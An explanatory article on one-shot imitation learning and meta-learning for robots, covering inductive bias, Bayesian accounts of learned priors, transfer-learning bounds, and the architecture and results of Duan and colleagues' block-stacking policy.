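# Meta-Learning and One-Shot Imitation: Learning a New Task from a Single Demonstration

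## The problem of learning a task from one demonstration

One-shot imitation learning is a machine learning method, used mainly for robots, in which a machine performs a new task after a single demonstration. A person or a program does the task once, and the robot then has to do it under different conditions, such as with the objects moved or its arm starting from another position. Ordinary imitation learning needs many demonstrations of each task, but a one-shot learner can manage with one because it has already trained on many related tasks. That earlier training is a form of meta-learning, or "learning to learn", in which training across many tasks reduces the data needed for a new one. Researchers have discussed meta-learning since the 1980s, and the first papers on one-shot imitation appeared in 2017.

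### A point robot and its landmarks

A *policy* is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A *demonstration* is a recording of one successful execution of a task. It contains the observation at each moment and usually the action that followed, but a video of a person also counts, even though it contains no robot actions. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) formally defines a *task* as a distribution over starting situations, an instruction in words, and a success function that assigns 1 or 0 to any sequence of states and actions. In one-shot imitation, the demonstration replaces the instruction. A *task family* is the set of related tasks from which the training and test tasks come.

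*One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a very simple family of tasks. The robot is a point on a flat surface, and its action is a push in two dimensions. Each task is to reach one of several landmarks on the surface, such as an orange square or a green triangle. The robot observes its own position and the position of every landmark, all of which change from one attempt to the next. These observations don't indicate which landmark is the goal, so the robot has to infer it from the demonstration.

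The simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy is *behavioural cloning*, a form of supervised learning that adjusts the policy until its output in each recorded state matches the demonstrator's action. Suppose the only recording shows a robot moving in a straight line from (0, 0) to an orange square at (4, 0), where it stops, while a green triangle lies at (0, 3). The policy's input consists of six numbers, the coordinates of the robot and the two landmarks, and only the robot's horizontal coordinate changes during the recording. The recording therefore contains no evidence about how the action should depend on the landmarks' positions, and cloning can fit it perfectly without learning this essential relationship.

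Suppose the square is now at (−1, 2) and the triangle is at (5, 0). If the cloned policy's output depends only on the robot's own position, the robot repeats the old run and stops at (4, 0), on empty floor. If the landmark coordinates also affect the output, their effect comes mostly from the random weights that training started with, and the robot ends up at an arbitrary position. Both failures happen even when the policy fits the demonstration perfectly. Small errors that accumulate during the run are a separate problem.

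More recordings help only partly. Thousands of runs to the orange square in shuffled layouts would produce a policy that reaches it anywhere but is useless for reaching the triangle. Pooling runs to both landmarks is no better unless something identifies the task in each run. In the original layout, half the recordings would begin with a push to the right, (1, 0), and half with a push upwards, (0, 1). A policy that minimises squared error would output their average, (½, ½), a diagonal push towards neither landmark.

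### What the learner has to bring

Several rules fit the single recording equally well, so the recording alone cannot determine which one is correct. The robot might be going to the orange square, to the point (4, 0), or to whichever landmark is farther away, or it might just be travelling four units to the right. Once the landmarks move, these rules lead to different places. A robot that goes to the point (4, 0) ends on empty floor, while one that goes to the farther landmark ends on the green triangle.

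A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one such rule over another. The term comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose definition Gordon and Desjardins quote as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is necessary, because a learner without it would have no grounds for choosing any action in the new layout.

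A useful bias for the point robot includes the assumptions that the goal is a landmark rather than a spot on the floor, that landmarks keep their identities but change position between attempts, and that the end of the run matters more than the route. The robot also needs the motor skill to steer to any given place. Duan and colleagues divide the general problem in much the same way, into dexterity and the communication of intent.

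Once all of that is in place, the robot needs the demonstration only to tell which landmark is the right one. With ten equally likely landmarks, that takes about 3.3 bits of information. Without a demonstration, the robot would guess right one time in ten.

Engineers write such assumptions in by hand in some systems, but a system can also learn them from other tasks. Duan and colleagues take the second approach by giving the policy a demonstration as an extra input. Their policy, π(*a* | *o*, *d*), gives the probability of each action *a* given the current observation *o* and a demonstration *d*. Each training example uses two recordings of the same task in different layouts. The network receives the first recording and a single observation from the second, and is trained to predict the action the demonstrator took at that moment in the second. Copying the path from the first recording gives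 the wrong action because the landmarks have moved. The error falls when the network identifies which landmark the demonstrator was heading for in the first recording.

Testing such a learner requires splitting the data at two levels, which Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) formalize in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers withhold whole tasks from training, and within each task they separate the examples used for adaptation from those used for scoring. The score on the withheld tasks then measures how well the learner picks up a new task.

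*Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes meta-learning from multi-task learning and transfer learning, which are easily confused with it. Multi-task learning trains one model on a fixed set of tasks and makes no distinction between training tasks and test tasks. Transfer learning takes a model trained on one task and continues training it on data from another. Meta-learning explicitly trains a model to learn new tasks efficiently. The review notes that transfer by continued training can generalise poorly when the new data set is very small, as it is with a single demonstration.

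Meta-learning thus has two processes running at different speeds, which Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, call the *inner loop* and the *outer loop*. The inner loop learns each individual task, and the outer loop trains across a series of tasks so that the inner loop gets better at learning. For the point robot, the inner loop uses one recording to choose a landmark, and the outer loop is the earlier training across tasks that made one recording enough.

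### What the word "one-shot" counts

"One-shot" counts the demonstrations of the new task. It leaves out everything the learner consumed beforehand, and that can be a lot.

In their main experiment, Duan and colleagues used a robot arm that stacks blocks into towers. A string of letters identifies each task. For example, "ab cd ef gh" means four towers of two blocks, with block A on block B, and so on. They collected 1,000 recordings for each of 140 training tasks, 140,000 in all, and then tested the policy on 43 further tasks. There were therefore more than 3,000 training recordings for every test task. A hand-coded program made the recordings easy to produce, but if a person had to guide the arm each time, collecting that many would not be worth the effort for 43 tasks.

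Training on many tasks beforehand is worthwhile only when there will be many later tasks to learn, or when the training data exist anyway. "One-shot" describes only the demonstration needed for each new task. Two systems that each need one demonstration may differ enormously in the prior training they required, and a comparison that leaves this out is little help in judging which of them learns better.

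### Four degrees of novelty

Authors also use the phrase "unseen task" for rather different things. It helps to order the cases by their distance from training.

The closest case is a new starting layout, where the task is familiar and only the arrangement has changed. For example, the task is still to reach the orange square, but the square is somewhere it has never been before. In the formal definition above, this is another draw from the same distribution of starting situations. Duan and colleagues describe their landmark tests as this kind, with new recordings and new layouts. Even this can be hard. With ten landmarks, the simplest of their three networks succeeded only about half the time.

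A new variation of a trained task changes some feature to a value that training did not include. The point robot might have to reach a purple circle when no purple circle had served as a goal in training. *GHOST* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, includes a real example. The robot's recordings show it hammering a blue pin or a pink pin, and in the test it must hammer a purple one.

A new combination puts familiar parts in an unfamiliar pairing or order. The 2025 survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* describes the ability to handle such combinations as solving new tasks by recombining known skills, objects and instructions. The robot recordings in *GHOST* cover plates on a table, plates in a bin and mugs in a bin, and the test is to put a mug on the table. However, *GHOST* is not a one-shot system. It splits control between a higher policy, whose training includes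 human demonstrations of the variations missing from the robot recordings, and a lower policy, which learns from those recordings alone. The combination is new only to the lower policy, so whether a task counts as new can depend on which component is being considered.

The tasks farthest from training require a skill that no training task contained. Suppose the point robot has only travelled to landmarks, and the demonstration shows it pushing the square into a corner. Pushing involves contact and friction, and the square slides off to one side unless the robot keeps correcting. The robot made no such corrections in training, so the demonstration has to show how to move as well as which goal to choose, which takes more than three bits of information.

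Vettoruzzo and colleagues explain that meta-learning assumes training and test tasks come from the same distribution. A task that needs a wholly new skill breaks this assumption, so the usual theory does not apply. A model may still learn such a task, but its success on new layouts or variations is weak evidence that it will.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp, because researchers have no agreed unit for "a skill". *GHOST* trains its robot to fold onesies and shirts, then tests it on a towel. This could count as a new variation of folding, or as a new skill, because a towel has no sleeves and needs a different sequence of folds. The number of training tasks also depends on how they are counted. Duan and colleagues treat towers that differ only in which block goes where as equivalent, and train on one from each such group. Four blocks can be stacked in 24 orders, so counting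 each order separately could give far more training tasks without adding any new kind of behaviour.

"One-Shot Imitation Learning" tests its method on 43 block-stacking layouts that were absent from training, so its claim of generalisation to unseen tasks is correct. But every layout is built by repeating one operation, placing a block on top of another, which the training tasks had already covered many thousands of times. The test therefore covers new combinations of a familiar skill. It provides little evidence for the general system the paper also anticipates, one that could accomplish an "overwhelming variety of tasks".

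### From "learning to learn" to one-shot imitation

Mitchell's 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that learners need bias because a learner that relies only on its examples cannot generalize beyond them. The argument leaves open where the bias should come from, and for a long time the algorithm's designer supplied it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different answer in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, so a system should learn its methods of learning too. It should treat every problem as at least two: solving the problem and improving the strategies for solving it. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his experiments showed no concrete case of a system working on itself in this way, and he judged the computers of the day clearly too weak for it.

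In a small experiment in the 1990s, Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* compared methods for learning to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after one image of each. Standard methods classified about 60% of new images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Methods that also used 100 images of each of five other objects (a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a drinks can and a book) reached about 75%. None of those extra images showed a shoe or sunglasses, but they could supply knowledge of how an object's appearance changes with rotation, size and lighting, which applies to shoes as well as hammers.

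In that experiment, a network trained on all the objects together, which is multi-task learning, reached only 62%. One of the methods that reached 75% had instead learned to judge whether two images show the same object, whatever the object is. Evidently it mattered what the learner extracted from the other tasks, not just that they were in the training data. The advantage of transfer also shrank as data grew. After 20 training examples, a standard neural network reached 88.4%, compared with 90.8% for the best method with transfer.

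In 1998 Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt gathered this line of work in a book, *Learning to Learn*, about algorithms that "can change the way they generalize". *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) takes from them a testable definition, by which a meta-learner improves faster on each new task, on average, than it did on past ones. The same paper describes a result by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues. After initial training, their recurrent network (a network with an internal memory that carries over from step to step) could get better at a new task through changes in its memory alone, while its weights stayed constant.

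By the mid-2010s researchers had methods for one-shot image recognition and fast trial-and-error learning, but imitation had lagged behind. Duan and colleagues observed that earlier imitation work treated each skill separately, and learning to imitate one did not speed up learning the next. Their 2017 policy keeps its weights fixed and takes the demonstration as an input, an approach similar to that of Hochreiter's network. In October 2017 Chelsea Finn, Tianhe Yu and colleagues published *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, which describes a method that uses the demonstration to change the weights.

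## How training on many tasks changes a learner's inductive bias

The 2017 imitation policy does no further training when it receives a demonstration, so whatever lets it handle a new task must already be in its weights. Hierarchical Bayesian inference, a statistical method, offers the simplest account of what that is. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, the probability of each possible task before any data arrive, which expresses the learner's inductive bias in numbers. The learner then uses the data to update the prior to a *posterior*, which gives more probability to the tasks that fit the data well. Ordinarily a statistician chooses the prior, but a hierarchical learner estimates it from many related tasks. A single example of a new task can then be enough to update it.

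### A prior learned from other tasks

Suppose a robot has to set down a cup θ centimetres to the right of a mark. Each task has its own hidden value of θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The demonstrator's hand is unsteady, so a demonstration shows the cup at *x* = θ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1.

A robot with no experience of the family can do little better than copy *x*. Its expected squared error is then the variance of the noise, which is 1.

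The robot now gets two earlier demonstrations of each of several thousand tasks. Two demonstrations of the same task differ only through noise, so the robot can work out from their differences that the noise has variance 1. Across tasks, the demonstrated positions have variance 2. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a variance of 1 for the correct positions, which are centred on the mark. Bayes' rule then weights a new observation by the task variance divided by the total variance, 1/(1 + 1), so the best estimate is *x*/2. A cup demonstrated at 1.2 centimetres should go at 0.6. The error of this estimate is (noise − θ)/2, and its expected square is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, half what it was before the robot saw the earlier tasks, with no more data on the new task.

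For a given θ, the halving rule has an expected squared error of (θ² + 1)/4, which grows quickly as θ moves away from the centre of the family.

| True value of θ | Error when halving *x* | Error when copying *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1 |

At θ = 5, far outside the family, the robot places the cup at 2.5 on average. This 2.5-centimetre shortfall adds 6.25 to the squared error, and noise adds another 0.25. The bias that helped inside the family now makes the robot much worse than one with no experience. The two rules have equal error at θ = √3, about 1.73, so halving also does worse on the most extreme 8% of tasks within the family.

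The learner's stated uncertainty is wrong in the same way. The posterior variance is 0.5 for every *x*, but the true expected squared error at θ = 5 is thirteen times that. Only about one task in 2,500 from the family produces an observation at least as far from zero as 5, so an observation near 5 should be a warning that the task is unusual. A rule that halves its input doesn't use this information.

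More demonstrations weaken the prior's influence, which reduces both its benefit and its harm. With ten demonstrations, the learned rule takes 10/11 of their average. At θ = 5 its error falls to 0.29, against 0.1 for the plain average. Inside the family its advantage also shrinks, with an error of 0.09 against 0.10. The advantage of transfer shrank in the same way in Thrun's experiment with shoes and sunglasses. A learner with one demonstration relies most heavily on its prior and has the least evidence to correct a bad one.

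### Baxter's bound

The cup example assumes thousands of earlier tasks. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) examines how many a learner needs. It extends a result that Baxter first gave for learned features in *Learning Internal Representations* (1995).

Baxter represents bias as a *hypothesis space*, the set of functions a learner can choose from. The learner needs many examples to find the right function in a large set, but a small set may not contain a good function, in which case no amount of data will help. A bias learner therefore searches through hypothesis spaces for one that contains good solutions to most of the tasks it encounters.

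In Baxter's main case the learner is a neural network. Its lower layers have *W* adjustable weights and compute *k* features of the input, which all tasks share. Each task then has its own output layer, with about *k* weights, that combines the features into an answer. With *T* training tasks, the number of examples that suffices for each task is

*n* = O(*k* + *W*/*T*),

where O( ) hides constants and the dependence on the desired accuracy. The cost of learning the features, *W*, is spread over all the tasks, while every task pays the cost *k* of its own output layer. With 10 features and 10,000 feature weights, and ignoring the constants, a single task needs 10,010 examples. With 100 tasks each needs 110, and with 10,000 tasks each needs 11. Once the features are in place, a new task needs only O(*k*) examples.

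Baxter shows that O(*W*) training tasks are enough for the features to suit new tasks, assuming that the training tasks and the new task are drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee covers average performance over the distribution, so individual tasks can still go badly. If the average error is 5%, for instance, up to one task in ten could have an error of 50% or more. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from outside the distribution.

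These are upper bounds on what learners need. For yes-or-no classification with a simple kind of network, Baxter proves a nearly matching lower bound on the examples per task. There is no such proof for the number of tasks, and the O(*W*) bound is probably far too high. In an experiment by Baxter and Peter Bartlett, features learned from 400 Japanese characters worked for about 2,600 others, even though the features had several hundred thousand weights.

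Even with unlimited training tasks, a new task requires about *k* examples. Learning from a single example is therefore plausible only when very little about the task remains to be learned, such as which of ten landmarks to choose. A demonstration also contains hundreds of observation-action pairs, which helps, but they all come from one run and are far from the independent examples that the theorem assumes.

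### Training tasks that cover the new one

Engineers usually choose robot tasks, often for convenience, rather than drawing them at random from a distribution. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) replaces the assumption of random draws with a condition on *task diversity*, which is how fully the training tasks together use the shared features.

Their learner works in two stages. It first learns a shared representation from *T* tasks with *n* examples each, and then freezes the representation and fits a small task-specific function to *m* examples of the new task. The resulting error on the new task, beyond the unavoidable minimum, scales as

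(1/ν) · √[(C(*H*) + *T*·C(*F*)) / (*nT*)] + √[C(*F*)/*m*].

C(*H*) measures the complexity of the possible representations, C(*F*) that of the task-specific functions, and ν the diversity of the training tasks. The left-hand term is the error from an imperfect representation, and the right-hand term is the error from having few examples of the new task. Halving the diversity ν doubles the error from the representation, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples per training task.

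Suppose every training task for the point robot is to stop directly above or below some landmark. The vertical coordinates never affect whether the robot succeeds, so a representation that discards them fits the training tasks perfectly. If the next task is to reach a landmark, the robot cannot learn it using that representation, however many demonstrations it receives. Even with a thousand landmarks and a million recordings, the training set would have no diversity in the relevant sense, because none of its tasks depends on vertical position.

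This also affects whether to collect more tasks or more recordings of the same tasks. Tripuraneni and colleagues contrast their bound with a 2016 result by Andreas Maurer and colleagues, in which the error scales as 1/√*T* + 1/√*m*. That formula doesn't include the number of examples per training task, which suggests that extra recordings of old tasks cannot improve performance on new ones. In the newer bound, all *nT* examples help reduce the error if the tasks are diverse. Extra recordings can improve the learner's estimate of features that the training tasks already cover, but they can't supply features that those tasks leave out.

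The theorem assumes that one representation fits every task and that inputs follow the same distribution in all of them. The second assumption is unrealistic for robots, because a robot that stacks blocks visits different states from one that opens drawers. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) allows the input distribution to differ between tasks and also covers dependent data, such as successive moments of one recording.

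### Guarantees for imitation

In 2020, Arora, Du and colleagues observed in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* that existing one-shot imitation methods came with no proof that past experience helps. They supplied one for behavioural cloning, using a representation shared across tasks and a separate linear policy for each task. In their bound, the number of demonstrations needed for a new task depends on the number of available actions and the length of the task, but not on the number of candidate representations, because the learner has already chosen a representation using the training tasks. A learner that starts from scratch has to make that choice using demonstrations of the new task, so the number it needs also depends on how many candidates there are.

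The proof assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, that each expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that some shared representation nearly reproduces every expert. The number of demonstrations it proves sufficient grows with the fourth power of the task's length in steps, a factor of 100 million for a task of 100 steps. The result explains why training on other tasks can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the bound is far too large to show that one is enough.

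*Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) also finds that the error divides into a part from the shared representation and a part from fitting the target task. *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning* (2023) argues that the 2020 result never relates the target task to the training tasks, so it cannot guarantee a benefit for any particular target. Guarantees that hold only on average have the same weakness, which matters to someone who needs to learn a specific task.

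Experiments support the theory's main trade-off. Arora and colleagues trained representations on demonstrations from 1 to 16 experts, each with a different task. In one test, a simulated swimmer had to move at a target velocity that varied between tasks. More experts always helped. But with only 2 or 4, learning from scratch overtook the shared representation once there were enough demonstrations of the new task, because the representation was frozen and more data could not correct it. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* describes a similar crossover in policies that act on camera images. Training on 5, 10 or 20 source tasks beat single-task training when target data were scarce, and more tasks gave a larger benefit, but single-task training did better when target data were plentiful. One-shot imitation has very little target data, so even an imperfect shared representation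 tends to help.

The way people demonstrate the training tasks may matter as well as the choice of tasks. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) derives a bound on generalisation to new tasks. The bound improves with more training tasks and worsens the more the demonstrator's behaviour depends on information about the particular task. An expert who knows where everything is can go straight to the goal, so a policy that copies this expert learns little about how to find a goal. An expert with less information has to search, and a policy that copies the searching learns a skill that transfers better to new tasks.

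### How a network comes to approximate Bayesian inference

Training can make a neural network behave as if it applied Bayes' rule, even though the network contains no explicit prior and no code for the rule. In the cup example, suppose a learner multiplies the first demonstration of each task by an adjustable weight *w* and is trained to predict the second demonstration of that task. Its expected squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*² + 1, which is smallest at *w* = ½. Minimising ordinary prediction error therefore produces the Bayesian rule, although the learner never receives the distribution of tasks or the true θ of any task.

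*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) generalises this argument to networks with memory. The training procedure draws a task at random and generates a sequence of observations from it, without revealing which task it is. The network predicts each observation from the ones before it, and its weights change to reduce the prediction error. This repeats over many tasks. Many tasks could have produced the same opening observations, so the prediction with the lowest average error is an average of the predictions for those tasks, weighted by each task's posterior probability. After training, the network can make such predictions with fixed weights, because it updates them through changes in its memory.

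Coin tossing is a simple example. If each coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the correct probability of heads on the next toss, after *h* heads in *t* tosses, is (*h* + 1)/(*t* + 2). After three heads in a row, it is 4/5. The calculation depends only on the counts of heads and tails, so the learner should end up in the same state after heads-then-tails as after tails-then-heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network for 1,000 rounds, each on 100 sequences of ten tosses, and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

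The argument extends to imitation when the network learns to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. At the start of a run, the ideal policy after a demonstration *d* is

π(*a* | *o*, *d*) = Σ P(θ | *d*) · π_θ(*a* | *o*),

where π_θ is the expert's policy for task θ and the sum runs over all tasks. If the demonstration leaves an 80% chance that the goal is the orange square and a 20% chance that it is the green triangle, the policy should head for the square with probability 0.8 and for the triangle with probability 0.2. A robot that makes this choice afresh at every step may waver between them. Ortega and colleagues warn of such instability and suggest updating the posterior only after longer stretches of experience.

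All this holds for a network that has reached the minimum of its training objective, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The network needs enough memory to distinguish all the histories that require different predictions, and in the worst case the number of such histories grows exponentially with sequence length. The theory also doesn't determine how the network behaves on sequences longer than those in training, or on tasks outside the training distribution.

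In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the claim on 14 small problems whose ideal Bayesian solution they could compute. In ten, the network predicted the next observation, and in the other four it chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. One prediction problem has the same numbers as the cup example, a prior of N(0,1) and a noise variance of 1. Across ten training runs per problem, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal solution.

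Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the trained networks and the Bayesian solution. They trained a second network to translate the memory states of one into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating the trained network's states into Bayesian ones worked very well, but the reverse didn't always work. The researchers suspect that the trained networks retain unnecessary detail, such as the order of the coin tosses, so that one Bayesian state corresponds to several network states. The internal comparison is weaker evidence than the agreement in behaviour, because on the slot-machine problems even untrained networks often had states that translated well. This is probably because a large random network keeps a nearly complete record of its inputs.

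That evidence comes from problems with two to four relevant quantities, training episodes of 20 steps, and test tasks drawn from the training distribution. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the memory with a short window of recent observations, performance dropped sharply. For a robot that sees camera images, nobody can compute the ideal Bayesian policy to compare against. The Bayesian account is well supported as a description of what training pushes a network towards, but there is much less evidence that it describes a large imitation policy after training. Mikulik and colleagues also describe model-agnostic meta-learning, which adapts by changing weights, as a form of hierarchical Bayes.

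### RL², the version that learns from reward

A network can also acquire a learning procedure from rewards, without an expert. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave a recurrent network its past observations, actions and rewards, and preserved its memory over several attempts at one task. A slow reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights across tasks to increase the total reward over all the attempts. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that this objective makes exploration worthwhile without an explicit instruction to explore, because information gained early raises the rewards in later attempts.

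On slot-machine problems, the learned procedure performed similarly to strategies designed by mathematicians. With 10 machines and 10 pulls, it earned an average reward of 6.7, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy proven optimal for endless play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 compared with 463.7. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as that strategy. The network could therefore represent the better procedure, but reinforcement learning had not found it. Expert actions were the more effective training signal, which favours imitation when an expert is available.

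### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, imply that if every possible rule is equally likely, no learner predicts unseen answers better than any other on average. Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner sees nine of the answers. Exactly half of the rules that agree with those nine give "yes" on the tenth, so every learner has a 50% chance of getting it right. Training on other tasks doesn't help if each task is drawn independently and uniformly from all possible rules, because earlier tasks then carry no information about the next.

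The conclusion depends on treating every rule as equally likely, but in real task families some rules are far more likely than others. For example, cups usually belong near other things on a table, and objects keep their identity when they move. The theorems leave open the possibility that one learner is better than another on such families, and that learning a bias from them is useful. They do rule out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable set of tasks, so meta-learning can't produce a bias that is good for everything.

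Meta-learning also needs some initial bias. Baxter notes that if the only available hypothesis space contains all possible functions, the learner cannot narrow it and so cannot learn a bias. Someone still has to choose the collection of candidate spaces, which Baxter calls the *hyper-bias*. This is often easier than choosing the bias directly. An engineer may not know which visual features a robot needs but still be fairly confident that some small set of features would work for all its tasks.

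Training on a broader range of tasks can correct a bias that is too narrow, but it increases error on the original tasks. If the cup tasks had variance 9 instead of 1, the learned rule would multiply the observation by 0.9 instead of 0.5. The error at θ = 5 would drop from 6.5 to 1.06, while the average error on the original narrow family would rise from 0.5 to 0.82. A robot can avoid some of this increase if the scene indicates which kind of task it faces. When the demonstration is the only clue, a learner prepared for more possibilities needs more evidence to choose among them.

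In practice, data limit how broad the training can be. *POIL* (2026), which proposes a rival approach, argues that learned one-shot imitators generalise only within the range of their training data, and that recordings with robot actions cost far more to collect than images or text. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023), a study of sequence models that learn from examples in their input, found that transfer can work with a reasonably small number of training tasks and works better the closer the new task is to them.

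## Policies that read the demonstration as an input

A *demonstration-conditioned policy* has fixed weights and takes the demonstration *d* as an extra input. Duan and colleagues introduced the policy π(*a* | *o*, *d*) in 2017, and later designs follow it, differing mainly in how they represent *d*.

### The training step

With one recording of a task as the demonstration *d*, training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error on observation-action pairs (*o*, *a*) from a second recording:

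‖π(*o*, *d*) − *a*‖².

If the actions are discrete, cross-entropy replaces the squared error and penalises the network for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability. At test time, the network receives the same demonstration at every step, along with a new observation.

In the block-stacking experiments, each observation lists the position of every block relative to the gripper and whether the gripper is open or closed, with no camera images. The network uses only the observations in *d*, so a new demonstration doesn't need to include actions. Training does require recorded actions, because it uses those from the second recording as targets.

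Duan and colleagues trained the stacking policy with both behavioural cloning on a fixed set of recordings and DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). In DAgger, the partly trained policy controls the arm, a scripted expert supplies the correct action for each state the arm reaches, and these new pairs join the training data. Cloning has no such corrections, so the researchers added random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording. The noise pushes the arm off its path, and the recording then includes the actions that bring it back. In preliminary experiments this noise was important for cloning to work well, and every reported experiment uses it. The two methods performed about equally, but the reported experiments did not test cloning from recordings without noise.

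### Landmarks, and how much structure to build in

Duan and colleagues used the point robot and its landmarks as a small test to compare three network designs that differ in how much of the solution the designer built in.

The first is a plain LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. It processes the demonstration step by step and produces a summary. A small second network then turns that summary and the current observation into an action. This design treats a landmark like any other pair of coordinates.

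The second network also processes the whole demonstration, but it outputs one weight per landmark, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies each landmark's *current* position by its weight and adds the results to get a target point. If the weights are 0.9 for the orange square, now at (−1, 2), and 0.1 for the green triangle, now at (5, 0), the target is (−0.4, 1.8), close to the square. This kind of weighting is called *attention*. Here it builds in the assumption that the goal is a landmark and moves with it, which the plain LSTM has to learn from data.

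The third network computes its weights from only the last state of the demonstration. This state is enough to identify the task because the robot is standing on the goal by then.

| Landmarks | Plain LSTM | LSTM with attention | Final state with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 93.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 9 | 83.8% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 85.9% | 100% |

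The table shows success rates on new demonstrations and layouts. On demonstrations and layouts from the training set, the plain LSTM reached 91.9% with ten landmarks and the other two reached 100%. All three therefore fit the training data well, and the differences in the table come mostly from how well they generalised.

The third network does best on this task family because its designer knew that the route never matters. This design has a limitation, which Duan and colleagues describe as a possible trade-off between expressiveness and generalisation. If the task were to reach the square by way of the triangle, the last state would look the same as for going straight to the square, and the network could not distinguish the two tasks.

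### Three modules for stacking blocks

Stacking is harder because the right action depends on how much of the task the robot has completed. A demonstration of "ab cd" covers two separate operations, and the robot needs one part of it before block A is in place and another part afterward. The stacking policy divides this work among three modules, which are trained together.

The *demonstration network* comes first. Because a demonstration can run to thousands of time steps, the network starts by discarding a random 95% of them, which is called *temporal dropout*. This shortens a recording of 1,000 steps to 50. The network then combines information across neighbouring time steps and across blocks. For each block, it can extract facts about the others, such as where the nearest one is. The output has 64 numbers for every block at every remaining time step, or 32,000 for ten blocks and 50 steps.

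Random deletion can remove important frames, so at test time the researchers drew ten different samples of the same demonstration and averaged the resulting action probabilities. For tasks with a single stacking operation, this raised success from 91.9% to 99.1%, probably because one sample can easily miss all the frames in which the block is already in place. The deletion may also have helped in training by slightly varying each demonstration every time it was used.

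The *context network* then picks out the part of the demonstration that matters at the current moment. It uses soft attention, which works with a query *q* and a list of items, each with a context vector *c*ᵢ to compare against the query and a memory vector *m*ᵢ to retrieve. Each item gets a score

*w*ᵢ = *v*ᵀ tanh(*q* + *c*ᵢ),

where *v* is a learned vector. The output is the average of the memory vectors, weighted by exp(*w*ᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ). With three items whose scores are 5, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.987, and the output is almost a copy of its memory.

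The context network computes a query from the current positions of the blocks and gripper, and applies it to the time steps of the demonstration. If block A is already on block B, a well-trained network should give high scores to the frames in which the demonstrator was at the same stage. The network then uses what it retrieves to apply attention to the blocks in the current scene. After several rounds it outputs 14 numbers, two for the state of the gripper and twelve for four sets of block coordinates.

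Those 14 numbers are the only input to the *manipulation network*, a small standard network that outputs the action. It receives neither the demonstration nor the names of the blocks, so putting A on B is the same problem for it as putting G on H. This explains how a policy trained on the tower "abcd", but on none of its reorderings, could build all 24 orders of the four blocks, with success rates between 82% and 95%.

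Duan and colleagues plotted the attention weights during a task with six stacking operations. The weights over time were high in about six separate regions of the demonstration, even though no one had marked where each operation began and ended. The weights over the blocks were mostly concentrated on one block at a time. The researchers had expected two, the block to pick up and the block to put it on, but the gripper only needs to aim at one of them at a time. The plots illustrate the intended mechanism, but they cover a single task, so they don't establish that it operates in every run.

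### Stacking results

A *stage* is the placing of one block on another. The researchers ran the policy 100 times on each of the 43 test tasks, with a new layout and demonstration each time. The table groups the results by number of stages. The scripted demonstrator is the hand-coded program that produced the training data.

| Stages | Scripted demonstrator | DAgger | Behavioural cloning | DAgger, final state only |
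|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 51.9% |
| 6 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 35.9% |
| 7 | 46.5% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |

The learned policy had a success rate of 18%, but the demonstrator, the program it imitates, reached only 29%. On tasks of up to six stages, the policy does about as well as the demonstrator, and it falls clearly behind only on the longest tasks. New block arrangements were no harder for it than familiar ones. With six stages, the DAgger policy succeeded on 51.5% of runs on training tasks and 50.6% on test tasks.

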